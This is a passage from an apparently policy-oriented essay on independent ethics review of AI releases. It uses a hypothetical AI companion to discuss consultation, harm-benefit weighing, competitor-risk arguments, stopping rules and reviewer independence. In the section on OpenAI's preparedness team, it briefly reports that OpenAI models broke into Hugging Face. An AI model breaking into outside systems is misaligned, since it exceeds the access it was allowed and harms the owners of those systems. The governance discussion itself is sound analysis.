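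The participants should see the record before the panel publishes it, so they can say whether the developer has understood them. The reviewers should attend the sessions or read full notes, because the developer could summarize "I would never let my son use this" as "some parents wanted more information".

### Secrecy, pay, fatigue and distance

The companion's developer may not want 30 strangers to know about its plans. Participants could agree to keep the product's name, launch date and technical details secret until the launch. After that, they should be free to say what they were asked and what they advised. If the developer won't accept this, the reviewers could describe "a voice companion that remembers what you tell it" without naming the company. The reviewers would learn less this way, because participants couldn't try the product.

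Participants should be paid. Feng and colleagues paid each expert $150 for 90 minutes. At that rate, five 90-minute sessions with six people each would cost the companion's developer $4,500, plus travel, translation and someone to run them. Teenagers and retired people should get as much as psychologists, since the reviewers need to know what each of them has seen. The panel should control the payments and pay people regardless of what they say.

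Some groups will be tired of being consulted. A charity for lonely older people could hear from every company that sells AI companions, and its members may stop attending consultations if nobody tells them what happened to their last suggestions. Reviewers should read what such groups have already published and ask only what they still need to know. The FDA warns that low attendance doesn't mean a community has no objection. If two teenagers come to a session planned for six, the reviewers should try a school or youth club instead of recording that teenagers weren't concerned.

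Distance is harder to handle, because the companion may have users in dozens of countries. The sedative trial gave every hospital the same templates and a few compulsory activities, then let each choose others to suit its area. A developer could use the same core questions everywhere and pay a local organisation to translate them and add its own. It still couldn't consult properly in 30 countries in two weeks. If it hosted the model, it could start in the two or three countries where it had consulted people and add others later, but if it released the weights for download, people everywhere could get the model on the first day.

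### Legitimacy without power

The main criticism of consultation is that it can make a decision look legitimate without giving the people consulted any power over it. Kallina and colleagues cite research on academic AI projects, most of which involved stakeholders without letting them influence the core objectives, and warn of "ethics washing". The companion's developer could hold workshops, change only a minor detail such as the colour of a button, and advertise a product "designed with young people". This would be worse than no consultation if it led parents to trust the companion more, as it might.

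Consultation can inform a review even if the participants don't make the decision. For example, a teenager who explains how her friends get round age checks improves the review. One argument against giving participants a veto is that nobody elected them and they can't make commitments on behalf of the people they resemble. In American emergency research, a committee decides whether a trial can go ahead, and it must make sure the consultation is adequate.

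These replies are convincing only if somebody with power has to listen. In the interviews by Kallina and colleagues, staff often knew what users needed but couldn't persuade their managers to act on it, so more workshops wouldn't have helped. A consultation run by reviewers who can delay a release is much harder to ignore than one run by the marketing department.

Kallina and colleagues go further and suggest a legally required impact assessment at the start of development, in which a company would have to report how it agreed the system's objective with the people affected. For the companion, that would mean asking lonely people whether they wanted an artificial friend or would rather have help meeting real ones. Six weeks before launch, the developer is unlikely to reopen that question, so it should tell participants at the start of the consultation which decisions they can still influence.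 It should also let them publish their own unedited statement beside the panel's decision.

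## Weighing the case, deciding, and checking afterwards

When the companion's panel meets to decide, it has the developer's release file, the reviewers' own scenarios and a record of what the people consulted asked for. Hospital ethics committees must also decide from a similar mix of facts about a patient, and they have developed several orderly ways of discussing a case.

### Three hospital methods

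Jonsen, Siegler and Winslade (1998), in *Introduction to Clinical Ethics, 4th edition*, sort the facts of every case under four topics: medical indications (the diagnosis, the outlook and what treatment could achieve), the patient's preferences, quality of life, and contextual features such as family, money and the law. Clinicians always take the topics in this order, which doesn't reflect their importance. They bring in principles such as autonomy only when they are relevant to the facts.

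One of the book's cases is Donald "Dax" Cowart, who suffered burns over 65% of his body in a 1973 gas explosion and repeatedly asked his doctors to let him die. Going through the topics first brings out two facts that a discussion of his right to refuse treatment could easily miss. His chance of survival rose from about 20% to almost 100% in six months, and his ability to decide was in doubt until a psychiatric consultation confirmed it. In the University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools*, clinicians then compare the case with a paradigm case, which has clear facts and a widely accepted answer, and look for ethically important differences.

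The US Veterans Health Administration uses a procedure called CASES, named after its five steps: clarify the request, assemble the information, synthesize it, explain the result, and support the process afterwards. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008) is the form for recording a consultation. Consultants state the conflict of values and then ask whether a particular action is ethically justifiable. If they haven't read the health record or visited the patient, they must explain why. They also identify who should make the decision, list the options they considered, and later find out what happened.

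Moral case deliberation is a group conversation led by a trained facilitator. *Bioethics education in clinical settings* (Stolper, Molewijk and Widdershoven, 2016) describes a ten-step version called the dilemma method through the case of Harry, a 56-year-old man with an intellectual disability. Someone had promised Harry that he could return to his old home after its renovation, but he was doing much better in his new one. His supervisor presented the case as a choice between letting him move back and making him stay, and named the downside of each. The group asked about the facts, listed what mattered to everyone involved and looked for alternatives.

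Each person then wrote down which option they thought was justified, which value supported it, which value it went against, how to limit the damage, and what they would need to act on it. The method doesn't require the group to agree, but most chose to keep Harry where he was. The discussion persuaded them that he cared more about people keeping their promises than about the old house, so they planned to have the carer who made the promise explain why it had been premature. Harry wasn't at the meeting, so nobody there could check this interpretation with him.

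The table turns the headings of all three methods into questions about a release.

| Hospital heading | Question about a release |
|---|---|
| Four topics: medical indications | What problem should the model solve, how likely is it to succeed, and what else might work? |
| Patient preferences | What do the people affected want and know, and which of them can refuse? |
| Quality of life | How would each group live with the release and without it, and who says so? |
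| Contextual features | Who profits, what does the law require, and who else feels the effects? |
| CASES: clarify | Which model, in what form and for whom, and which values conflict? |
| Assemble | Have we read real conversations and met users? If not, why not? |
| Synthesize | Who has the right to decide, and which options can we justify? |
| Explain | Can the people affected find and understand our reasons? |
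| Support | When will we learn what happened, and who will fix the causes? |
| Dilemma method: the two options | What do people lose if the developer releases the model, and if it doesn't? |
| Values of those involved | What matters to each group, and who checked this with them? |
| Alternatives | Is there a plan between release and refusal? |
| Individual judgements | What does each reviewer choose, and despite what? |

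All three methods work less well when there is no single patient. The panel has to go through the four topics separately for lonely adults, teenagers, users' relatives and fraud victims, and the method has no rule for weighing one group against another. The grandmother who gets a call in a cloned voice would come under "contextual features", although she could lose her savings. In hospitals, working out who has the right to decide often settles a case, because it is usually the patient or a relative. The developer has the legal power to release the companion, but the people at risk never gave the developer that authority.

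A further problem with moral case deliberation is that it needs a real experience. *Addressing harm in moral case deliberation* explicitly excludes hypothetical cases, and a release that hasn't happened is hypothetical. A trial can provide real cases, such as a moderator's decision about whether to contact a user in distress. The method can work outside clinical care. *Evaluation of moral case deliberation at the Dutch Health Care Inspectorate* describes eight 90-minute sessions in which a regulator's staff discussed their own cases.

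The panel reviewing the companion could use CASES to organise its work and the four topics to sort the facts about each group. Its reviewers could then write down their judgements before voting, as in the dilemma method. This last step matters most, because a reviewer who has already written "despite the risk to teenagers" can't easily forget that risk if the chair is enthusiastic about the release.

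### Benefits to many and severe harm to a few

Suppose the companion would make 600,000 of its 2 million users somewhat less lonely and seriously harm between 20 and 400, the range the reviewers estimated earlier. If the panel thinks one serious harm outweighs more than 30,000 of these small benefits, it should refuse the release even if only 20 users would be harmed. If it thinks the number is below 1,500, it should approve the release even if 400 would be. Between those figures, the decision depends on how many users would be harmed, and better evidence is worth waiting for. Any decision implies a judgment about how many small benefits one serious harm outweighs, though reviewers may dislike naming a number.

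Some philosophers reject this kind of sum and hold that no number of small comforts can justify one death. Few societies follow that rule, since they allow traffic that kills some people and saves many others time. But most drivers accept a small risk for the sake of their own journeys. An ordinary adult who uses the companion does much the same, while the grandmother faces a risk without benefiting from it.

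The average also hides differences between users. Suppose half of the serious harm falls on the 1% of users who were already in crisis when they signed up. At the highest rate, that would be 200 cases among 20,000 people, or one in 100, compared with an average of one in 5,000. A safeguard for people in crisis might then do more good than a small improvement for everyone.

Risk managers haven't settled how to combine such different risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a principle from other industries that accepts a new risk if an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere makes up for it. The paper also says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. One such risk should make the companion unacceptable if the people who bear it get no benefit and can't avoid it, because benefits to others,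 such as a widower's better evenings, don't compensate them.

Reviewers also have to compare the release with what would happen without it, and the harms AI causes can be easier to notice than its benefits. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) illustrates this with doctors who use AI to read scans for cancer. In its invented figures, a clinic has an 80% chance of noticing that a doctor missed a cancer because of the AI, but only a 1% chance of noticing that the AI helped a doctor find one. Using the AI raises the expected value of the diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 on the paper's scale. But the clinic's own expected value falls to 0.15 once blame for noticed errors is counted, so the clinic has a reason to reject a tool that helps its patients.

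Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. A September 2023 report found that Cruise's taxis had caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ones. About a week later, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors took the taxis off the road. The case is less clear-cut than Lehner and Yeo suggest, because the regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Even so, the companion's reviewers face a similar bias, so they should look for benefits as actively as for harms.

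### "Others already offer this"

The developer will probably argue that people can already get AI companions elsewhere, so its own release adds little risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this kind of marginal risk. The companies mostly use it to justify weaker safeguards, but the same reasoning can justify a release. It has five steps:

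1. Available models already do what our model does.
2. Those models are no better protected than ours.
3. Anyone who would suffer harm from our model, or use it to harm others, would otherwise use one of them.
4. Our release therefore adds little to the total harm.
5. A release that adds little harm is acceptable.

The first two premises concern other companies' products, which a developer may know little about. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models' capabilities, may rely on exaggerated public claims about rival models, and often can't see a competitor's safeguards. A developer that wants to launch has a reason to resolve these doubts in its own favour.

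The third premise is more plausible for fraud than for harm to lonely people. A fraudster who already has a good free voice model doesn't need the companion's weights. But he may not know about that model or be able to run it, or he may get better results by combining the two. Many of the companion's users, by contrast, won't have had an AI companion before. If 1.5 million of the 2 million users would otherwise have used an equally risky product, the release still exposes 500,000 new people and adds between 5 and 100 serious harms. Williams and colleagues make the same point about suicide and bad health advice, where the harm is likely to grow with the number of people exposed.

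The fifth premise fails when many developers rely on it. If ten developers each raise the total risk by 5%, the risk grows by about 63%, although each can truthfully say that it added little. Together, they create the situation that each cites as its excuse. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each employer could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all of them liable. The developer with the weakest safeguards may also set the standard for everyone else.

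A defender can reply that this objection points to a problem with the industry, but that one small developer may not protect anyone by withholding the companion's weights if equally good voice tools are free. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends lighter measures for models well below the frontier for a similar reason, though it acknowledges that most evaluations don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

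Another reply is that a company can limit its use of the argument. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards after a competitor's release only if it rigorously confirmed the facts, found no meaningful increase in overall risk, announced the change and stayed more protective than the competitor. These limits are sensible, but a company can be slightly more careful than a very careless competitor and still be careless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that such a clause makes a company's risk tolerance depend on other companies, when the company should set it in advance.

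The panel could instead compare the release with a fixed baseline, such as the risk before any AI companions were on sale. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fixed standards are more consistent but could handicap a careful developer whose competitors have weaker safeguards. A developer can also report both figures. According to thezvi, Anthropic intends its risk reports to be candid about a model's absolute risk even when the marginal risk is small.

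The panel reviewing the companion should accept the argument only for a specific harm, and only if the developer supplies test results for both products and states the absolute risk. If the weights and the existing tools give similar test results for voice fraud, that counts in favour of publishing the weights. For dependence and self-harm, the panel should reject the argument unless the developer can show that nearly all the companion's users would be switching from products at least as risky.

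### Four outcomes and a dissent

| Outcome | When it fits | What the panel must write down |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The plan is justified as it stands | Its reasons and the date the approval ends |
| Approve with conditions | Specific changes would make the plan justified | Each condition, who checks it and when |
| Defer | A missing fact could change the answer | The fact, who will supply it and the deadline |
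| Refuse | No change the developer will accept would be enough | Its reasons and what a new application would have to show |

A nervous panel will prefer the two middle outcomes, deferral and conditional approval. It may defer repeatedly to avoid refusing, or approve a bad plan on a condition that any developer could meet, such as "continue to monitor wellbeing". Staged release is a better condition if the panel states in advance what would let the developer expand the release and what would require the developer to stop. Without those criteria, staging only slows the launch.

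Reviewers who disagree should be able to say so in public. The Veterans Affairs form uses a yes-or-no tick box to record whether the parties reached agreement, which is too little detail for a release that may affect millions of people. The panel should publish the vote and any dissent in the dissenter's own words, and let the dissenter decide whether to sign it. A dissent is most useful if it includes a prediction, because readers can check later who was right.

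A published decision could follow the model of hospital ethics practice. Baylor College of Medicine's (2026) procedure for ethics cases requires a clear critique of one's own reasons, a response to that critique, and back-up plans. The Veterans Affairs form also covers the options considered and why each was or wasn't justifiable. The decision should also list any information the reviewers couldn't see, since their approval may depend on it.

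### The decision on the companion

By the time the panel decides on general access, 5,000 adults have used the companion for a month. Suppose the developer found that the companion missed three hints about self-harm. That is between the number the reviewers expected at their lowest estimate of the rate of serious harm and the number they expected at their highest. But the reviewers had to guess how often a missed hint leads to serious harm, so they keep the whole range of estimates.

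They choose to allow 200,000 users first. Another trial with 5,000 people would be too small to teach them much, and a release to all 2 million could produce 400 serious harms. With 200,000 users, the panel expects between 2 and 40, so counting them can distinguish the best case from the worst. This means learning from harm to real people, so the developer has to tell users before they sign up that the release is at an early stage and which harms the developer is watching for.

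| Part of the decision | What the panel publishes |
|---|---|
| Question | Given the conflict between relieving loneliness and risking severe harm to a few, is it justifiable to offer hosted access to 200,000 adults? |
| Outcome | Approved with conditions for six months, by four votes to one. |
| Evidence | The release file, a month's trial and five consultation sessions. We read conversations only from users who agreed to this. |
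| Options rejected | Release to 2 million, because we can't rule out 400 serious harms. Another small trial, because it would teach us little. Waiting, because some lonely adults would go without help. |
| Main objection and reply | "You are experimenting on lonely people." They are adults, they will know the risks we know of, and they can leave. This is a weaker answer for anyone in crisis, so we have added a safeguard for them. |
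| Conditions | No under-18s until a new version passes 3,000 test conversations without a bad response. Trained staff answer alerts at all hours. The panel can inspect the monitoring data directly. |
| Dissent | "I would have allowed 20,000. I expect at least ten serious harms before we understand the first three." |
| Still undecided | Access for teenagers, and the release of the weights. |

### Testing the rule "pause at 10"

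The panel adds a stopping rule that requires the developer to pause if 10 users suffer confirmed serious harm within the six months. Before anyone is hurt, the panel can test whether the rule is as strict as it sounds by calculating how often it would lead to a pause. The table assumes that cases occur independently.

| True rate over six months | Expected cases among 200,000 | Chance of a pause if all cases are reported | Chance if a tenth are reported |
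|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | About 1 in 20,000 | Practically none |
| 1 in 20,000 | 10 | 54% | Practically none |
| 1 in 5,000 | 40 | Practically certain | About 1% |

The rule works very well if the panel hears about every case. It almost never stops a product at the lowest rate and almost always stops one at the highest. But if people report only a tenth of the cases, the panel should expect four reports at the highest rate and has only about a 1% chance of receiving ten. The companion would stay in use, and the panel would wrongly believe that its stopping rule was working.

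Lowering the threshold to two reports would help if people reported only a tenth of cases. The panel would then have a 91% chance of pausing the release at the highest rate and a 2% chance at the lowest. But if people reported every case, the chance of pausing at the lowest rate would be 59%. Since the panel doesn't know what share of cases people report, it could use both thresholds. After two confirmed cases, the reviewers would meet within two days to read the records, and after ten, the release would pause automatically.

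Either rule can fail if "confirmed" is badly defined. In US national surveys, roughly one adult in 200 reports having attempted suicide in the past year. If the companion's 200,000 users were typical, about 500 of them would attempt suicide in six months even without the companion, so the panel can't simply count attempts. Someone outside the product team has to read the conversations and judge whether the companion probably contributed. If the developer makes that judgement, or demands proof that the companion was the only cause, the count may never reach ten.

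Confirming a case also takes time. At the highest rate, the tenth case would come after about six and a half weeks on average, and four or five more would occur during a three-week investigation. The panel should therefore set a deadline, perhaps five working days, after which an unresolved case counts as confirmed.

It should also define a pause. A sudden shutdown could harm users, so a pause should normally mean admitting no new users and fixing the fault while existing users keep their access. If the companion itself is putting users in danger, the developer should shut it down and have staff ready to help them.

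### Continuing review

The data monitoring committee used in clinical trials is a good model for this work. It is a small group of doctors and statisticians, independent of the sponsor, who review the results while the trial is running. They often know which patients received which treatment when the researchers don't. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. It agrees its rules in advance, partly because a committee that looks often enough will eventually see an alarming difference by chance. With the usual 5% test at each of five looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

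In 1989, such a committee recommended stopping two widely prescribed heart-rhythm drugs in a large American trial because more patients were dying on the drugs than on a placebo. People with heart disease often die anyway, so no single death could have revealed the problem, and the committee needed the placebo group to see it.

The companion's cap on users makes a comparison group possible. If 400,000 adults apply, the developer could admit half by lottery and survey both groups about their sleep, friends and loneliness. The comparison could show whether the companion leaves people more or less isolated, which no stopping rule based on serious harm would reveal. It wouldn't detect the rarest harms, because 40 extra suicide attempts on top of about 500 could easily be chance.

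Reviewers should also look at how a user's conversations develop over months. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats with the teenager over several months. A monitoring program that checked each chat separately could miss such a pattern.

The panel could meet every two weeks for the first two months and monthly after that, as well as before any change to the companion's memory, manner or safeguards. Its approval should end after six months unless the panel votes to renew it, so that the developer has to keep supplying evidence. Even a careful case for release can't rule out a danger nobody thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that, for this reason, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) may create a false sense of security.

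### Signs of an empty process

A review can have forms, meetings and a stopping rule and still change nothing. A long run of releases with no refusals and no changed plans is one warning sign. A panel that normally changes one plan in five would have about a 1% chance of leaving 20 in a row unchanged. Refusals alone are a poor measure, because developers may improve or withdraw weak plans before the vote. Stanford's panel eventually supported every project in its first year, but some researchers changed their designs during the review.

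Another sign is that nobody checks the conditions. An outsider can pick one condition from a published decision and ask who checked it, when, and what they found. For the companion, the panel could call the alert line at three in the morning to see whether anyone answers.

The reasons may also be written only after the launch. People who already know the outcome can find reasons for it, and they tend to leave out the objections that nearly changed their minds. The lawyer who holds the reviewers' fees could keep a copy of the decision dated before the launch, so that nobody can quietly rewrite it.

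Finally, a company may reinterpret its rules when they get in the way of a release. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that commitments seem to give way when they conflict with shipping a model. One example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, which tracks such policies, argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment and calls the episode an evasion of the rules. That is a critic's reading, but such disputes will continue if the developer alone interprets the rules. If the companion's developer and its panel disagree about what a condition means, the panel's reading should apply until the panel changes it in writing.

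## Whether reviewers have stayed independent in practice

The companion's panel has its fees held in a lawyer's account, a veto over releasing the weights, and the right to interpret its own conditions. Few reviewers have had all three, but many have had to judge an organisation that paid or appointed them. The longest record of this is in medicine, where companies have paid for the review of their own research for decades.

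### Boards that charge the companies they review

An American drug company testing a new product can often pay a commercial review board instead of using a university's. The GAO calls these boards independent, meaning only that they don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research. They reviewed 25% of the research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have inflated the later figure by restricting research at universities and hospitals.

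Sponsors like commercial boards partly because they are fast. In the GAO's small sample, two commercial boards took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two boards at research institutions took about 18 weeks. The faster reviews aren't necessarily careless, since commercial boards often meet every week and pay their members, while boards at research institutions rely largely on unpaid volunteers with other jobs. But most of the 11 experts the GAO consulted worried that boards owned by private investors might pay less attention to harm because of the emphasis on profit or speed. Three thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to please a client.

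Investors have also merged many of these boards. In 2021, two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to commercial boards, or roughly 44% of all drug research. A company that large can afford to lose a client, and a sponsor who dislikes its decision has few other boards to choose from. But its owners may also be invested in the companies whose research it reviews.

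### The fake study

Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress how GAO investigators had tested the review system. They invented a device to help women heal after surgery, a company with a mailbox but no office, and a researcher with forged credentials, then sent a plan for a human trial to three commercial review boards.

One board unanimously approved the trial after minor edits and described the plan in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, and nobody there checked. The second board asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the plan, and one of its employees later called the plan "junk". A member of the third board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", and that board voted unanimously to reject it.

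Coast IRB in Colorado approved the trial. According to figures presented at the congressional hearing, it had rejected one of 356 proposals in five years, while its revenue had more than doubled. The low rejection rate is weak evidence of leniency by itself, because boards usually ask for changes instead of refusing. Coast's approval of the fake study is much stronger evidence. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that Coast announced its closure the next month. Leniency did eventually put Coast out of business, but only after government investigators had submitted the fake study.

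Three boards are too few to show how common the problem was. Even if the investigators had chosen them at random, the result would be consistent with an approval rate for such a study of anywhere from 1% to 91% among commercial boards. But they chose boards with light paperwork, which may have been laxer than most.

The hearing also dealt with sponsors who shop for a lenient board. BioWorld reports that Congressman Bart Stupak, speaking for the committee, said the committee wanted to know whether researchers chose boards for speed and low cost. The GAO's investigators had set up a fake board with no medical expertise and advertised "Fast Approval!" Five companies made inquiries, and a sixth, perhaps out of carelessness rather than dishonesty, asked the board to approve a new clinic for a trial of invasive surgery.

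A sponsor can get a dangerous study approved by shopping among review boards, even if most boards are strict. If each board has a one-in-three chance of approving the study, a sponsor who can try three boards has about a 70% chance of at least one approval. An AI developer could do the same with outside assessors and publish only the most favorable report. The companion's developer should therefore have to tell its panel who else has reviewed the product and what they said.

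### Conflicts on university boards

Boards that don't charge fees have conflicts too, because universities and hospitals depend on research money and their staff often work with industry. The GAO summarises a 2015 study in which Campbell and colleagues surveyed members of academic review boards. Among members who reported a conflict, 20% didn't always disclose it, 32% didn't always leave the room when the board considered the study concerned, and 25% had voted on such a study, which federal rules forbid. In a 2005 survey, 45% said they didn't always disclose conflicts, so behaviour seems to have improved. Both surveys rely on people admitting to misconduct, so the true figures may be higher.

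The business interests of the organisation that runs a board create a conflict for the whole board. Federal rules don't require boards to manage this conflict, though 10 of the 11 boards in the GAO's sample had some procedure for it. Five of the six commercial boards barred people involved in business operations from membership, and four of the five boards at research institutions barred people who bring in research funding. Some of the experts said there was no evidence that the recommended practices lead to more ethical decisions.

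The commercial boards did worse on one measure. Only two of the six made routine visits to research sites, compared with four of the five boards at research institutions. But none of those four reported routine visits when they reviewed research for other institutions, so distance may explain the difference better than money does.

This evidence doesn't show whether fee-paid boards protect people as well as university boards do, because nobody has a validated measure of protection. The companion developer shouldn't assume that an unpaid professor will be more independent than a paid firm, especially if the professor's lab depends on the developer for computing time.

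### Google, Axon and OpenAI

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one of the eight members, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. The council had not yet reviewed anything, so Google wasn't reacting to an unwelcome judgement. But the company had chosen the members with little consultation and could end the council simply by announcing it.

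Axon's ethics board lasted for years and gave the company advice it did not want. In 2022, a majority of its members advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. The company paused the project after a public outcry, and nine board members resigned. Resigning can draw attention to a bad plan, but each member can do it only once, and it leaves the company with fewer internal critics.

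OpenAI's internal preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

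OpenAI denies this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff divide the work by subject, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone still judges a model's risks as a whole. The team was never independent of OpenAI, but the dispute shows how easily a company can rearrange its internal reviewers without outside consent.

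### The Oversight Board's money and powers

Meta's Oversight Board has lasted much longer. Meta, then called Facebook, announced it in 2018, and the board selected its first cases in October 2020. It has 20 members from around the world (Oversight Board, 2026). In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, which covers its first five years, the board reports that members serve fixed terms and that its money is in an irrevocable trust. If Meta dislikes a decision, it can't take back money it has already committed.

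The trust needs further payments, however. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, Carozza, the board's co-chair, announced that Meta had committed enough to keep the board running through 2028. The board can therefore criticise Meta in 2026 without losing this year's budget, but it will need another payment to operate in 2029. An irrevocable trust protects reviewers better from sudden punishment than from a sponsor who gradually loses interest.

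Other clients would make the board less dependent on Meta. Ainauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a summary of an Engadget report, says that some AI companies have privately signalled they are open to working with it. Meta has so far declined to proceed with the process that would allow this. The report also mentions dwindling investment in the board.

The board's strongest power is over individual posts. If it rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 decisions by July 2026, or about three a month since the first in January 2021. The Engadget report *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* describes these as a tiny fraction of the millions of requests the board receives, and says a decision can take months.

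The board's recommendations could affect many more people because they concern Meta's general rules. Meta must respond to them publicly but doesn't have to adopt them. By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The board says Meta has adopted about 75% of its recommendations. Its five-year report describes these as "implemented", while Yoshino and Lemos say Meta has adopted them "either whole or in part".

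That difference matters because a company can accept the easy parts of a recommendation and ignore the rest. The percentage also gives a small change to a notice the same weight as a major change of policy, and board members may avoid recommending things they know Meta will refuse. Still, the board seems to have had some real influence. After it objected to Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", Meta adopted most of its recommendations. The board's data team then found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word had risen by 19.5%. There was no comparison group, so events in the news could explain part of the rise, but Meta did change its rule on a word that had led to more removals than any other.

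### What the Oversight Board couldn't stop

In January 2025, Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without input from its Oversight Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and others urged the board's members to resign together. The coalition wrote that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight".

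The members didn't resign together, and the board has continued to influence how Meta carries out its policies. Turner reports that the board later agreed to advise on the global expansion of Community Notes, a system in which users add context to posts. Meta had already chosen this system to replace professional fact-checkers in the United States, and the board had no say in that choice.

The board stayed on and is still willing to criticise Meta, which funds it. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reports a harsh judgement, which is good evidence that the board's members can reach and publish an unwelcome conclusion. The board's weakness is its limited reach. In its five-year report, the board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

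A panel reviewing an AI companion with the Oversight Board's powers could order the developer to correct one bad reply to a teenager and recommend better training for the model. The developer could still launch the companion without asking the panel. It would be sensible to copy the Board's funding, but the panel would need a different remit to cover the release decision.

Nossel (2026), a member of the board, draws on her experience there in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Meta's trust fund binds the company in a similar way, since it can't reclaim the money if it dislikes a ruling, but nothing prevented it from making the 2025 policy changes. Yoshino and Lemos credit Nossel with the criticism that Anthropic's constitution,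 its published principles for its Claude models, has no enforcement mechanism.

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board addressed AI companies in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), a Chinese news flash, the letter's main demands are that an oversight body have diverse members, be independent of the companies it oversees and not work in isolation. The last demand fits the board's history, since it had no regulator or second institution to turn to when Meta changed course. The board would like to work with AI companies, so it may benefit if they take its advice, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

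An essay in Just Security goes further and treats the board's origin inside Meta as one of the board's flaws. It proposes several layers of oversight, including independent boards, civil society groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. A developer could close or ignore one of these, but closing or ignoring all of them would be harder.

### How reviewers lose their independence

The most familiar threat to reviewers' independence is repeat business. A commercial board's managers can work out, without being threatened, that strict reviews may send sponsors elsewhere. The Oversight Board has a milder version of this problem each time its funding runs down. An outsider can check when a reviewer's money runs out and who decides whether to renew it.

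Reviewers can also lose control of the information they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Employees can fill some of the gaps if they feel safe talking. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, warn its oversight bodies that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and that this weakens accountability to third parties. They give only their side of a disputed dismissal. But if they are right about the fear, an assessor at OpenAI could learn less than before, even with a generous contract.

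The hope of a future job is harder to see because it may never appear in a contract. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close ties among AI companies, the organisations that evaluate them and the charities that fund the evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight, a nonprofit in this field, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar AI companies from owning or governing their embedded evaluators, and would limit business ties and pay. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's longer guidelines misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In one hypothetical example, the company offers an evaluator a job at four times their salary during the evaluation,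 and the evaluator worries that they would lose both the job and any future access if they wrote a critical report.

These criticisms give reasons why evaluators might be lenient, but they don't show that any particular report was. People who move between companies and evaluators also spread knowledge. Balesni, one of the dismissed OpenAI researchers, had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Excluding everyone with past ties would lose some of that knowledge, but banning job discussions during a review would not. The fear of losing access is harder to remove, because disclosing conflicts of interest doesn't oblige a developer to invite a critic back.

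A developer can also narrow what its reviewers may judge. If the companion's developer reclassified emotional dependence as "product research", the panel could keep its members, budget and veto over the weights yet never discuss the harm most likely to affect users. The best protection is a rule letting the panel decide whether a disputed subject falls within its remit.

Finally, a company can dissolve its review panel. Google did this openly, but a company could get the same result by leaving seats empty or moving the staff to other teams. The companion's developer could agree to give six months' notice before closing the panel and to let it finish any review already under way, so that the developer couldn't avoid an unwelcome decision on the weights by closing the panel first.

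### Whether a developer can fund an independent reviewer

Some critics argue that reviewers can't be independent of a developer that pays them. The table lists the steps of that argument and a possible reply to each.

| Step | Reply |
|---|---|
| The developer chooses the reviewer. | Somebody else could assign one. |
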